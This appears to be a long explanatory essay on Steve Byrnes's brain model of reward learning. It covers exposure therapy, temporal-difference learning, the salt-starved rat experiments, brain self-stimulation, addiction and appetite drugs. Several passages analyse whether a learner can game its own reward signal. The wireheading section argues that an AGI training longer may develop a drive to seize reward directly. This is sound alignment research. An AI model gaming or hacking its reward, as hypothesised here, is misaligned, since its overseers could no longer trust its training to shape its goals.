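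Digestion is his standard example. Most of the time, the stomach prepares for food to the extent that a Thought Assessor predicts a meal. If food arrives and the stomach isn't ready, the steering subsystem overrides the prediction upward. If the stomach has been ready for a long time and no food has arrived, the subsystem overrides the prediction downward.

Byrnes thinks exposure therapy works by a downward override. The psychiatrist David Burns has described wanting to join the crew of a school play despite his fear of heights. His drama teacher had him climb a twelve-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then the fear suddenly vanished and didn't return. On Byrnes's reading, the situation didn't change, so the Thought Assessor kept predicting terror and the steering subsystem kept deferring to it, until an innate circuit cut off the alarm because staying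 in that state uses a lot of energy. The Thought Assessor had no error to learn from until then. With α = 0.5, repeated overrides of g = 0 would reduce a prediction of 0.875 to 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11. Burns was apparently cured by one override, so either his learning rate was very high or the override lasted long enough to count as many.

Experiments on mice suggest that exposure weakens the innate reaction itself, as well as any learned prediction of it. Mice flee or freeze when a dark shape looms overhead, but less so after many harmless repetitions. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* reports that this reduction in fear was long-lasting, but that pairing the shape with a shock to the feet quickly brought the fear back. As the fear faded, responses also weakened in the superior colliculus and in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region involved in defence.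 In *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning*, repetition likewise reduced activity in another part of the midbrain.

The results after the shock fit Byrnes's account better. The mice were afraid of the shape again and behaved much as they had at first, but the responses in the superior colliculus and periaqueductal grey stayed low. The relearned fear depended on a group of cells in the hippocampus that the original, innate fear had not needed.

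The update rule so far covers a single prediction that ground truth corrects directly. Most of life consists of long stretches with no ground truth, during which the situation keeps changing. Temporal-difference learning deals with these stretches by letting each prediction correct the one before it. For the value function, which forecasts reward, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received between them, and γ discounts later rewards. The learner then adds αδ to V(s). If things look better than they did a moment ago, δ is positive and the earlier forecast goes up, even if no reward has arrived.

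Byrnes's example is a man who feels cold downstairs and goes up to get a sweater. Suppose putting it on gives a reward of 1, γ = 1, α = 0.5, and he starts with no expectations.

| After trip | Forecast downstairs | Forecast on the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The first trip teaches him nothing about being downstairs, because he didn't yet expect anything good from the stairs. The expectation of reward moves back one step per trip, which is far too slow for long plans. Byrnes points out that at 0.3 seconds per step, someone would need to take about ten million holidays before learning to look forward to one a month ahead. He answers that the thought "I'm getting my sweater" is in mind both downstairs and at the wardrobe, so a forecast that attaches to it at the wardrobe is available downstairs on the next trip.

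Byrnes departs from the textbooks in one other way. The usual equation adds the reward to the next forecast, whereas in his version the steering subsystem uses only one of them as the target, the ground truth in override mode or the next forecast in deferral mode. His reason is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20, as it should if the brain added up all the pain. The two versions give the same result in the sweater example, where the only reward comes at the end. They differ over moments without reward, which the textbook equation counts as a reward of zero and Byrnes counts as no information.

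### When a false prediction lasts

We can use these rules to work out fairly exactly whether a learner can deceive its own steering subsystem. Someone might expect a new restaurant's soup to be delicious, with p = 1, when it is in fact horrible. Each bowl supplies a ground truth of 0, so p falls to 0.5 after the first bowl, 0.25 after the second and 0.125 after the third, by which point the illusion has mostly gone.

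Suppose a man is convinced that his unfinished novel will make him famous, and he enjoys thinking about it. No innate detector can evaluate a novel, so the steering subsystem defers and returns his own prediction, p, as the ground truth. The correction is α(p − p), which is zero, so p is still 1 after he has spent a thousand evenings thinking about the novel.

Discounting could erode his hopes without any outside evidence. If γ = 0.9 and no reward arrives, a constant forecast of 1 produces an error of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. With α = 0.5, the forecast drops by 5% at each step and is below half its original value after fourteen steps. Byrnes leaves discounting out of his simplified model but says the brain may use it. People hold hopes like this for decades, so any such erosion must be very slow or easy to counteract.

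So the learner can do little about what the ground truth will be, but it has a good deal of influence over whether it arrives. The novelist can leave the manuscript in a drawer. This fits the working definition of manipulation, and it can happen without any plan, because sending the book to a publisher feels worse to think about than polishing it, and the novelist tends to drop the worse thought.

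The same mechanism also preserves unhelpful errors. Someone with a phobia of basements who always hurries out never gets the override that Burns got on his ladder. Her fear drops as she leaves, and by the temporal-difference rule this should lower the fear predicted by whatever she was thinking just before, which was leaving. She learns that leaving a basement is safe, but she learns nothing about staying in one. So a long-lived false prediction isn't by itself a sign that the learner is gaming its reward.

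Byrnes argues that a person can't simply choose to believe whatever feels best, because the cortex's model of the world learns by predicting what the senses will report, and reward doesn't directly train it. Someone at a desk in Boston can't sincerely think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, however nice it would be. Byrnes was replying to a commenter who thought that if the wish to believe something good felt as pleasant as the belief, "humans would be reward-hacking all day". In an older post, *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, which he now considers partly out of date, he wrote that if a brain trained its vision with a reward for seeing beautiful ocean views, it would end up seeing the ocean everywhere.

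The strongest protection in this arrangement is probably that accuracy trains both the circuits that model the world and the Thought Assessors, while reward mainly affects which of the available thoughts a person keeps thinking. As Byrnes says, this still leaves room for motivated reasoning, because people can choose which evidence to look at and which questions to drop. He also hasn't fully explained why wishing and believing feel so different. He thinks the two thoughts don't overlap in the relevant way, but he declined to say why because he doesn't want to discuss those details of the brain's algorithms in public.

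An override can also occur without a cause in the outside world. Byrnes's example is laughter, which is pleasant in itself. In his theory, an innate circuit produces laughter when there are signs of mild danger along with signs of safety, as when someone tickles a baby. In adults, learned predictions can supply both kinds of sign, so a man lying alone in bed can think of something funny, laugh, and get a real burst of reward. People can also make themselves cry by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, although they can't cry just by deciding to, as they can wiggle a thumb. Neither does much harm, and both suggest that a thought can sometimes trigger the ground-truth signal as well as the prediction of it.

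The cortex may have an even more direct influence on innate reactions. Xiong, Liang and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory cortex controls sound-driven innate defense behaviour*, artificially activated neurons that run from a mouse's auditory cortex to the inferior colliculus, the midbrain's centre for hearing, which was enough to make the mouse flee. *Atypical cortical feedback underlies failure to process contextual information* describes signals from the visual cortex that help the superior colliculus take account of context. For example, a mouse has good reason to ignore looming shadows in autumn, when most are falling leaves. Letting the learner adjust a detector in this way makes the detector better but less independent. Neither paper suggests that mice use these pathways to get rewards they haven't earned.

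### Innate circuits as teachers

The most direct evidence that something like this teaching happens in real brains comes from Keller and Dudman's 2025 preprint, *Cortical control of innate behavior from subcortical demonstration*. They placed mice, with their heads held still, on a platform that could turn cold. Untrained mice made a kind of jump, pushing off with their hind legs, within seconds of feeling the cold. When a cue predicted the cold, the mice learned within tens of trials to jump early and avoid it.

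Keller and Dudman then used light to silence the front part of the cortex. The mice stopped avoiding the cold but still jumped when they felt it, so only the learned jump needed the cortex. More surprisingly, mice learned to avoid the cold even if they'd had no chance to practise jumps driven by the cortex. Keller and Dudman propose that the innate jumps, driven by older circuits, served as demonstrations from which the cortex learned.

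This is close to what Byrnes needs, since an innate reaction trains a learned circuit to produce the same reaction earlier, on a cue that evolution couldn't have foreseen. However, the experiment doesn't test Thought Assessors, because it concerned a movement and the frontal cortex, whereas Thought Assessors are supposed to predict involuntary reactions and to sit mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Findings also conflict somewhat on which part of the cortex matters. A later version of the preprint's abstract describes sustained prefrontal activity as critical for avoidance, but in *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions*, silencing the medial prefrontal cortex had little effect on mice's learned avoidance. The two studies used different tasks and silenced different areas, so both results could be right.

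Teaching can also go from the cortex to the circuits beneath it. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* describes rats learning highly stereotyped movements. Once the rats had mastered these, they could perform them without the motor cortex, which seems to have been needed only to train the lower circuits.

*A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* provides some of the best evidence that the teaching signal is distinct from the reaction. Mice needed certain neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, part of the brainstem, to learn fear from a visual threat but not to defend themselves against it immediately. *A basal ganglia circuit for learning to suppress escape behaviour* tracked dopamine signals to the tail of the striatum. These signals responded to looming shapes and faded as mice learned not to run. They didn't fade in mice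 that failed to learn, and stimulating them during training made learning less likely. These results are what one would expect of a supervisory signal. But damage to the tail of the striatum abolished escape altogether, which fits poorly with Byrnes's account, because he puts the striatum on the learning side and the escape is supposed to be innate.

Smell is a more serious problem for Byrnes's theory. He assigns much of the amygdala to the learning subsystem and suggests that innate reactions to smells use a separate pathway. But *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour* reports that mice's inborn attraction and aversion to odours depended on a stereotyped circuit through part of the amygdala. *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (Howe, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also places innate judgments of smell there. Byrnes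 could move this region to the steering side, as he did with the pallidum, and keep the rest of the theory. Even so, at least some circuits in the amygdala are evidently not Thought Assessors, although it is one of the main places where he expects to find them.

The best-known candidate for an innate teacher in human babies is a tendency to look at face-like patterns. John Morton and Mark Johnson argued in 1991 that newborns have this tendency and that it gives the cortex plenty of faces to learn from. The mechanism can be very simple, because it only has to choose the training examples. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that extends this idea. The model starts with a detector for one thing setting another in motion and uses it to learn what hands look like. Since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the model can then learn to work out where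 someone is looking. This shows that a crude innate cue can be enough to learn a fairly abstract concept, but it doesn't show that babies learn it this way.

Research on songbirds bears more directly on reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Asterisk reports that dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these signals, so it performs the song without revising it. The bird compares its singing with a memory, whereas Byrnes's imaginary bird has a brainstem that can recognise a good song by itself. Reward can therefore depend on something the animal has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires. Marblestone thinks the bird first builds something like a Thought Assessor for how well its song matches and then uses it to train its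 singing. This is plausible, but the dopamine signals could instead come from a specialised song circuit with no counterpart in other animals.

Fruit flies offer some support for the idea of many predictors, each with its own supervisor. Their brains have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which go to different compartments of the learning centre. Byrnes expects mammals to have dozens to hundreds of such predictors for bodily reactions alone. He makes the testable prediction that a particular small group of cells in the amygdala is connected to goosebumps in everyone, but that what activates the group depends on the person's experience. He says that what he has read seems consistent with this, but that he doesn't have very solid evidence either way.

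Other parts of the account have had even less testing. Byrnes worked out the behaviour of the two-mode circuit in his head and hasn't simulated it. No experiment described here recorded a steering circuit switching between override and deferral. The strongest claim about self-deception, that a false prediction can last indefinitely while the steering subsystem defers, therefore rests on the model. Byrnes is also unsure how the brainstem would turn learning up or down as attention shifts. In an earlier version of the spider example, the Thought Assessor learned only while the person was looking at something, not while imagining it. But therapists treat phobias partly by having patients imagine what they fear, which would be hard to explain if learning always stopped during imagination. In the 2026 revision, Byrnes moves this rule to a circuit that reads bodily feelings and suggests that the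 brain may have several predictors of the same reaction, each with its own rule for when to learn.

The theory would be more convincing if it also explained cases it wasn't designed for. An obvious case is filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to follow its mother, because an innate drive has to become attached to one particular bird. Byrnes lists imprinting in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, but calls his ideas about it "half-assed speculations" and says he has read little of the large literature on it.

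## Salt-starved rats and a reward that changes without practice

In the spider example, the steering subsystem responds to a given prediction the same way every time. But many of its innate rules also depend on the state of the body, as when hunger raises the reward for a bowl of soup. If the learner can't set the state of the body at will, it can't fully control how its own thoughts are scored. The most striking evidence comes from rats that suddenly wanted something they had always found disgusting.

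### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with three metal levers. When the first lever came out of the wall with a sound, salt water ran into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The solution was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as the sea, and it made the rats gape in disgust. When a second lever came out of the opposite wall, the rat got sugar water, and when a third came out, it got nothing. Nothing the rats did, including pressing the levers, affected whether the liquid came.

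The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least fifty pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected them one night with a diuretic and a hormone, which together imitate the signals of a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so this state should have been new to them.

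The next day the salt lever came out again, but without any salt water. The first time it appeared that day, the rats approached it and began sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active. More than 80% of them also responded to the salt lever by licking their paws or sticking out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes good.

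Later that day the rats got the salt water again and now seemed to like it, but this didn't make the lever any more attractive. After several days with free access to a milder salt solution, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test. The rats' response to the lever was instant, but the drugs had had all night to work by then, so Byrnes isn't quite right to describe the rats as changing almost instantly upon injection.

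Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. In rats that had the deficiency and were exposed to the lever, Fos was up by 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum involved in motivation, and by more than 450% in the midbrain area that supplies the accumbens with dopamine. The deficiency alone had smaller effects in fewer regions. The 21 rats were split among four conditions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and Fos builds up too slowly to show which region responded first.

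### How Byrnes explains it

The temporal-difference learner of the previous section would fail this test. Suppose it has given the salt lever a value of −1. A lack of sodium doesn't change that stored value, which rises only after the learner tastes the salt again. If each pleasant taste is worth 1 and α = 0.5, the value rises to 0 after the first taste and 0.5 after the second. The rats, however, approached the lever before they had tasted the salt again.

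In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the rats had learned to predict both salt and something bad. On his account, a Thought Assessor sends the steering subsystem the same "salt is coming" signal whether or not the rat is short of sodium. The steering subsystem then follows an innate rule that marks the current thought as good if the rat expects salt and lacks sodium. Natural selection would have strongly favored such a rule, because a lack of salt can be fatal and an animal may not get many chances to learn.

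Byrnes offers a possible explanation for why a rat would chew a lever that has never done anything. In a later comment on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, a 2020 post he has since partly disowned, he suggests that the brainstem in effect encourages whatever the rat is thinking about. In the wild, an animal that expects salt is usually doing something to get it, so the brainstem encourages the right action. In the experiment, the rat is thinking about the lever because the lever has just appeared.

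### Other explanations

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, the pull of a cue is

r + log κ

where r is its learned value and κ (kappa) reflects the current state of the brain and body. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a salt lever with r = −2 stays at −2. If the deficiency raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 and the lever's pull becomes +1.

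But the same boost would raise the third lever's value from 0 to 3, and the rats went on ignoring it. κ must therefore act only on cues for salt, so the brain has to store what each lever predicts as well as how good or bad it was. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, also conclude that the rats must have known what was coming. They concede that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it, and say nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm.

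Perhaps the cortex itself senses the salt deficiency, remembers that the lever brings salt, and plans to go there. To do so, it would have to know that salt would help. If it had learned only from past rewards, it couldn't connect the unfamiliar feeling of deficiency with a taste it remembers as horrible. It could learn the connection by testing imagined situations on the real reward function, as AlphaZero can check an imagined position for checkmate. Byrnes doubts that a brain can do this, because the real reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several brain regions, and an animal can't easily run all that on a hypothetical case. Someone who thinks the cortex has innate knowledge, as Pinker does, could reply that it knows about salt from birth.

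Experiments on rats without a neocortex count against an explanation that relies only on the cortex. Wolf, Dicara and Braun (1970), in *Sodium appetite in rats after neocortical ablation*, found that these rats still drank more salt solution when they were short of sodium, though this shows only that the appetite survives. Dayan and Berridge cite a more relevant 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill, in which rats without a neocortex could still revalue something they had learned about salt. But the operation spares the striatum and much of the amygdala, which Byrnes puts on the learning side, so the study doesn't show that the hypothalamus or brainstem did the revaluing. The result is also a little awkward for Byrnes, whose Thought Assessors get most of their information from the cortex.

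A rival that would survive the surgery comes from Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*. In their model, the brain learns a separate value function for each kind of reward and weights each one by the body's current need:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Here x is the situation, each V is the forecast of one kind of reward, and each m is the current need for that reward. Suppose the salt lever has a salt forecast of 1 and m for salt is −1 in a well-fed rat, so the lever is worth −1. If salt deficiency then changes m to +1, the lever's value immediately becomes +1. Millidge and colleagues reproduced the rats' change of behaviour in a simulation of the experiment, which a standard temporal-difference learner could not do.

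Their model is much like Byrnes's. In both, the animal learns about salt separately from how good salt is, which depends on the body's need. The models differ in how far ahead the animal can predict each kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues give every kind its own long-range forecast. Byrnes's model has one long-range forecast, of how good things are in general, and many bodily predictions that fade within seconds or when the animal is distracted. In his model, an innate rule can rescore only the bodily predictions.

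An older experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine supports Byrnes's view. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The simplest version of the Millidge model predicts that they would press more, since pressing had always led to something to drink. Byrnes thinks the results differed from those of the salt experiment because these rats had to wait for their drink. In the salt experiment, the liquid arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In related work, rats that had learned to press for food when very hungry kept pressing when they were full, but often didn't open the flap.

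A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague looks like a counterexample but probably isn't one. Rats that were short of sodium immediately pressed a lever more, even though they'd have had to walk to the salt water. But they pressed just as much if the lever had previously opened the door to plain water and the salt door had opened by itself. Byrnes infers that being in the cage made them expect salt, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing for an excited rat to do.

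He is also unsure of his explanation of the main experiment. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their feed presumably tasted a little salty. If so, their general value function could have learned that salt is good when the body lacks it, and then applied this to a much saltier taste. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking by controlling the rats' sodium from early life.

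The most direct test would be to record the learned salt prediction in the same rats before and after the injection. Byrnes expects the prediction to stay the same while the steering subsystem's response to it changes. If the cortex instead works out the new value itself, the change should appear in the cortex first. Adding a delay between the lever and the salt would also help, because on Byrnes's account even a few seconds should greatly weaken the effect, while a planner could easily allow for the delay. Existing evidence from place preferences doesn't separate the explanations. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, found that sodium-deprived rats preferred a compartment where they had drunk salt water, and that reversing their state reversed the preference. But the rats had tasted the salt in that compartment, with no delay.

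### What the learner can't set

If Byrnes is roughly right, a good score for expecting salt requires both a prediction of salt and a body that lacks sodium. The learner supplies the prediction, but it can't create the deficiency by thinking about it, so a rat with enough sodium would feel only disgust however often it predicted salt. The learner can change the body only by acting, for example by eating salt, and then the signal changes because the need has changed.

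A rat that does lack sodium has more opportunity to cheat, because it might just imagine salt and enjoy the reward. In the original version of his 2020 post, Byrnes proposed that the brain rewards the thought of salt. After commenters objected, he proposed instead that it rewards changes in the expectation of salt. If a daydream raises the expectation from 0 to 0.8, the rat gets a reward of 0.8, but it loses 0.8 when it drops the daydream, so it gains nothing overall. Byrnes now thinks this probably isn't what happens in the salt experiment, but he still thinks it applies elsewhere.

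The post also considers how the steering subsystem detects that the cortex is thinking of salt. One option is to reward the cortex for sending a signal whenever the animal tastes salt. Byrnes saw that the cortex might then learn to send the signal whenever the body was short of salt, whatever the cortex was thinking about. He preferred a separate predictor that learns from the taste buds, because a false alarm then produces a correction instead of a reward. He later added that these corrections may not be enough, and that the cortex could still end up in control.

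### How independent is the body's signal?

All this assumes that the steering subsystem has its own information about the body, and for sodium it seems to. When sodium is low, the body releases the hormone aldosterone. *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons* (2024) traces the resulting appetite to these neurons, a small group in the hindbrain. Aldosterone probably doesn't act directly on the forebrain, where no cells have both its receptor and the enzyme HSD2. However, according to the review *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure*, activating HSD2 neurons alone doesn't produce a salt appetite, and silencing them doesn't completely remove it. A second hormone, angiotensin II, also contributes.

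Hunger's effect on reward is similarly specific. AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, make an animal seek food and eat. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026) reports that stimulating them increased the dopamine response to food, but not to a drug or an object that wasn't food. When no food was present, stimulating them didn't raise dopamine. Thirst seems to work the same way. *Need selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses* notes that water deprivation strengthens the dopamine response to cues for water. It is less clear that dopamine creates the desire. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the response of rats' dopamine neurons to salt depended on their sodium balance, but blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't affect their salt appetite.

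A more serious complication is that AgRP hunger neurons do more than track the body's current energy supply. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) took food away from mice at the start of the night, when mice normally eat. AgRP activity rose within an hour, before any significant change in three hormones that signal the body's energy supply. A second group of hypothalamic neurons appears to signal to the AgRP neurons that food will be scarce, and mice ate less while the researchers silenced this group. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* found that AgRP activity rose within seconds when mice lost access to food.

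Predictions can also reduce hunger. Cues for food quiet the AgRP neurons before the animal eats, and the review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* says that this depends on having learned what the cues mean. So the learner has some influence over the signal that is supposed to constrain it. In principle, an animal could make itself less hungry by expecting a meal that never comes.

Walker and colleagues' recordings suggest that this wouldn't work for long. When they gave food to a hungry mouse, activity in the second group of neurons dropped within seconds, before the first bite, but then gradually recovered. AgRP activity stays low for much longer after a meal, probably because the gut signals that food has arrived. This resembles Byrnes's picture, in which the steering subsystem acts on a prediction for a while and then overrides it. It is still unclear whether learned predictions can also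 shift the signal for sodium, but they might do so through part of the amygdala, which connects directly to the HSD2 neurons.

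## Electrodes, drugs, neurofeedback and meditation

The salt-starved rats couldn't choose how good the thought of salt felt, because that depended on how much sodium their bodies had. But an electrode or a drug can produce the reward signal, or something close to it, without any of its normal causes. A few people also seem able to activate their own reward circuits just by thinking. These cases are the closest that brains come to wireheading, and they give some idea of why it isn't more common.

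### Electrodes and lasers

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, two psychologists at McGill University in Montreal, put electrodes into the brains of fifteen rats. Each rat could press a lever to send a weak current through its electrode. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, pressed more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. It averaged 742 presses an hour while the current was on and almost none while it was off. Electrodes in some other places had no such effect, and a few made rats avoid the lever. In later experiments, rats pressed for 24 hours without stopping to eat, drink or rest, and eventually collapsed.

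A current affects every cell and fibre near the electrode's tip, so these experiments couldn't show which ones mattered. Researchers can now make a single type of neuron sensitive to light and switch it on with a laser. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, did this with dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Mice readily learned to press a lever for the laser alone. Animals pressing for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice didn't. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each burst of light, the mice changed how fast they pressed, as if they were aiming for a steady rate of stimulation rather than as much as they could get.

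In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) found that mice pressed similarly fast and steadily for light stimulation of the ventral tegmental area (VTA), the midbrain region that supplies the nucleus accumbens with dopamine. The mice soon pressed less once the light stopped. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes an experiment in which some mice kept stimulating themselves even when doing so also shocked their feet.

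None of these animals had to plan anything. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, a laser activated a mouse's dopamine neurons whenever the mouse made one particular movement. At first the mouse made that movement more often, but it also did more of anything similar and more of whatever it had been doing a few seconds earlier. Only with repetition did it narrow its behaviour to the movement that triggered the laser. So an animal can start wireheading by accident, provided that someone has built a device that its ordinary movements can trigger.

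Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, gave patients portable boxes with buttons for stimulating their own brains. In 1963 he described a man with epilepsy who most often pressed a button that made him irritable. The man said it brought him close to recovering a memory. A high rate of pressing therefore doesn't prove pleasure. In 1972 Heath and a colleague reported that another man had stimulated himself between 1,000 and 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they took the box away. The man was gay, and the experiment is now notorious because they were trying to make him heterosexual.

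Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported a more informative case in 1986. Surgeons had placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She also tampered with the device to make the current stronger. Yet at times she begged her family to limit her access to it, and then demanded it back. Her case shows that a person can wirehead and also want to stop, but doctors publish cases like hers because they are extraordinary, so we can't tell from them how common such behaviour would be.

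### Why knowing about a reward isn't wanting it

Byrnes describes wireheading as possible but not inevitable, because a person's world model can predict intense feelings that their Thought Assessors don't. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would cause very intense feelings, he feels hardly anything when he imagines taking it. His world model contains the information, but his Thought Assessors have never had an intense experience of cocaine to learn from, and reading neuroscience papers doesn't train them much. He points out that people get addicted to cocaine after using it, not after reading about it.

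This matters because, on his account, the Thought Assessors evaluate a plan using what they have learned so far, not what they would have learned after it succeeded. Suppose a man has learned to value gardening at 0.6. He knows that pressing a button would give him a reward of 10, but he has never pressed it, so the thought of pressing it has a learned value of 0. If he picks the plan with the higher learned value, he will garden. An agent that picked the plan with the most predicted reward would press the button at once. Now suppose the man presses the button by accident. With a learning rate of 0.5, its learned value rises from 0 to 5, and the next day he presses it on purpose.

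Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a wish for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, a willingness to do anything for it. He roughly equates the weak drive with wanting to feel good, which nearly everyone does, and thinks it would be hard to keep out of an AGI. He thinks the strong drive is trivial to avoid, because the learner only needs to have come to value something other than reward at least once.

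Meeting Byrnes's condition doesn't seem to be enough to protect a person from wireheading. After the accident, the man in the example still values gardening at 0.6, so he meets the condition, but he will choose the button whenever he can't do both. He might do a great deal for it, though not absolutely anything. Protection from wireheading depends on how strong a person's other desires are compared with their desire for reward, and a single powerful experience can change that.

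Byrnes thinks learned values have to move some way toward the reward function, or it couldn't shape the learner's goals at all. But he also thinks that if they matched it perfectly, the learner would want to wirehead. His claim that wireheading is "not inevitable" therefore depends on the learning being incomplete. That is probably a safe assumption for a person, who lives for a few decades and never tries most things, but less safe for an AGI that trains for much longer and explores far more.

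The animal experiments fit the argument but hardly test it, because nobody can tell a rat in advance what the lever will do. Human drug use is a better test. Plenty of people first take a drug because of what they have heard about it, which looks like a counterexample. Byrnes could reply that they already valued novelty, their friends' approval or feeling good, and that what they heard linked the drug to one of these. This is plausible, but it means information alone can sometimes lead to the first dose, after which the drug itself can reinforce its use.

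### Addiction, and harm that people foresee

Cocaine makes dopamine linger after neurons release it, and other addictive drugs raise dopamine in other ways. Most people who try these drugs don't become dependent, so one strong experience isn't always enough to cause addiction. James Anthony and colleagues estimated in 1994, from a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54, that about 32% of people who had ever used tobacco had at some point become dependent on it. The figures were about 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol. A household survey misses people in prison, people living on the street and people whom the drug has killed, so the true shares are probably higher, though still below half.

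These figures support Byrnes's claim that other desires can compete with the desire for a drug, but they don't show why this happens in some people and not others. Many users took a drug only once or twice. Drugs also cost money, take time to find and have unpleasant effects, whereas the rats' lever was free and worked instantly.

Drugs may also prevent learned values from levelling off as they normally do. In temporal-difference learning, the error δ shrinks to zero once the learner fully expects a reward. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that a drug like cocaine adds a boost, D, that no expectation can cancel, so δ never falls below D. With a learning rate α of 0.5 and D = 0.2, every dose raises the value of taking the drug by at least 0.1, without limit, while the value of a natural reward of 1 levels off at 1.

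A rat that already expects food from one cue learns little about a second cue shown with the first, because the expected food leaves no error to learn from. If Redish's model is right, cocaine should always leave some error, so the rat should learn about the second cue as well. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that the first cue blocked learning about the second, just as it does with food. Cocaine may still distort the error signal, but evidently not in quite the way Redish supposed.

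Addicted people often foresee the harm and continue anyway, which is more awkward for Byrnes. If a planner judges a plan by what it wants now, and a smoker wants to live to eighty, why doesn't the thought of lung cancer make the cigarette unappealing?

Part of the answer is that foreseen harm has the same weakness as foreseen pleasure. A smoker who has read about lung cancer knows about it without having experienced it, as Byrnes does with cocaine. Someone who has smoked twenty cigarettes a day for ten years has been rewarded within seconds about 73,000 times. On Byrnes's account, it would be surprising if reading about cancer had a stronger influence than those rewards.

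This doesn't cover people who have already suffered the harm, such as a drinker who has lost a job. Timing matters here because the brain gives credit or blame mostly to whatever is in mind when the reward or punishment arrives. The drinker was thinking about the taste of whisky when it felt good, but was probably thinking about the manager when the bad news came. The brain can connect nausea to food eaten hours earlier, because neurons for taste stay in a special state for hours after they fire, but it has no similar mechanism for connecting a lost job to a drink. One of Byrnes's readers had a brother who loved mushrooms until he ate some, got carsick on a mountain road and vomited, after which he hated them.

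Some people dread what a drug is doing to them and still take it. Byrnes holds that preferences apply to thoughts, not directly to outcomes, so the same act can appeal to someone under one description and repel them under another. "A drink now" may appeal to a person while "the drink that ends my marriage" repels them, and what they do depends on which thought is in mind when they decide. This sounds true to life, and it would explain why the woman with the thalamic electrode kept giving up her stimulator and asking for it back. But it could explain abstinence as easily as relapse, so addiction is only weak evidence for it.

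Berridge has long argued instead that drugs make the brain's "wanting" system oversensitive. An addicted person may then feel a growing pull toward a drug that they enjoy no more than before. Under either explanation, addiction isn't evidence against Byrnes's claim about planning, because the drug has become one of the person's present desires. But it does show that planning based on present desires offers little protection after the first few doses.

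### Turning down a drive

People who take semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, act on their own steering signals for nearly the opposite reason. The drug imitates a gut hormone that signals fullness, and it acts partly on the hindbrain and hypothalamus. John Wilding and colleagues reported in 2021 on a trial of 1,961 adults who were obese or overweight. After 68 weeks of injections and advice on diet and exercise, those on semaglutide had lost 14.9% of their weight on average, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo. Participants in a follow-up regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping the injections, because the drug had suppressed the drive to eat without permanently changing it.

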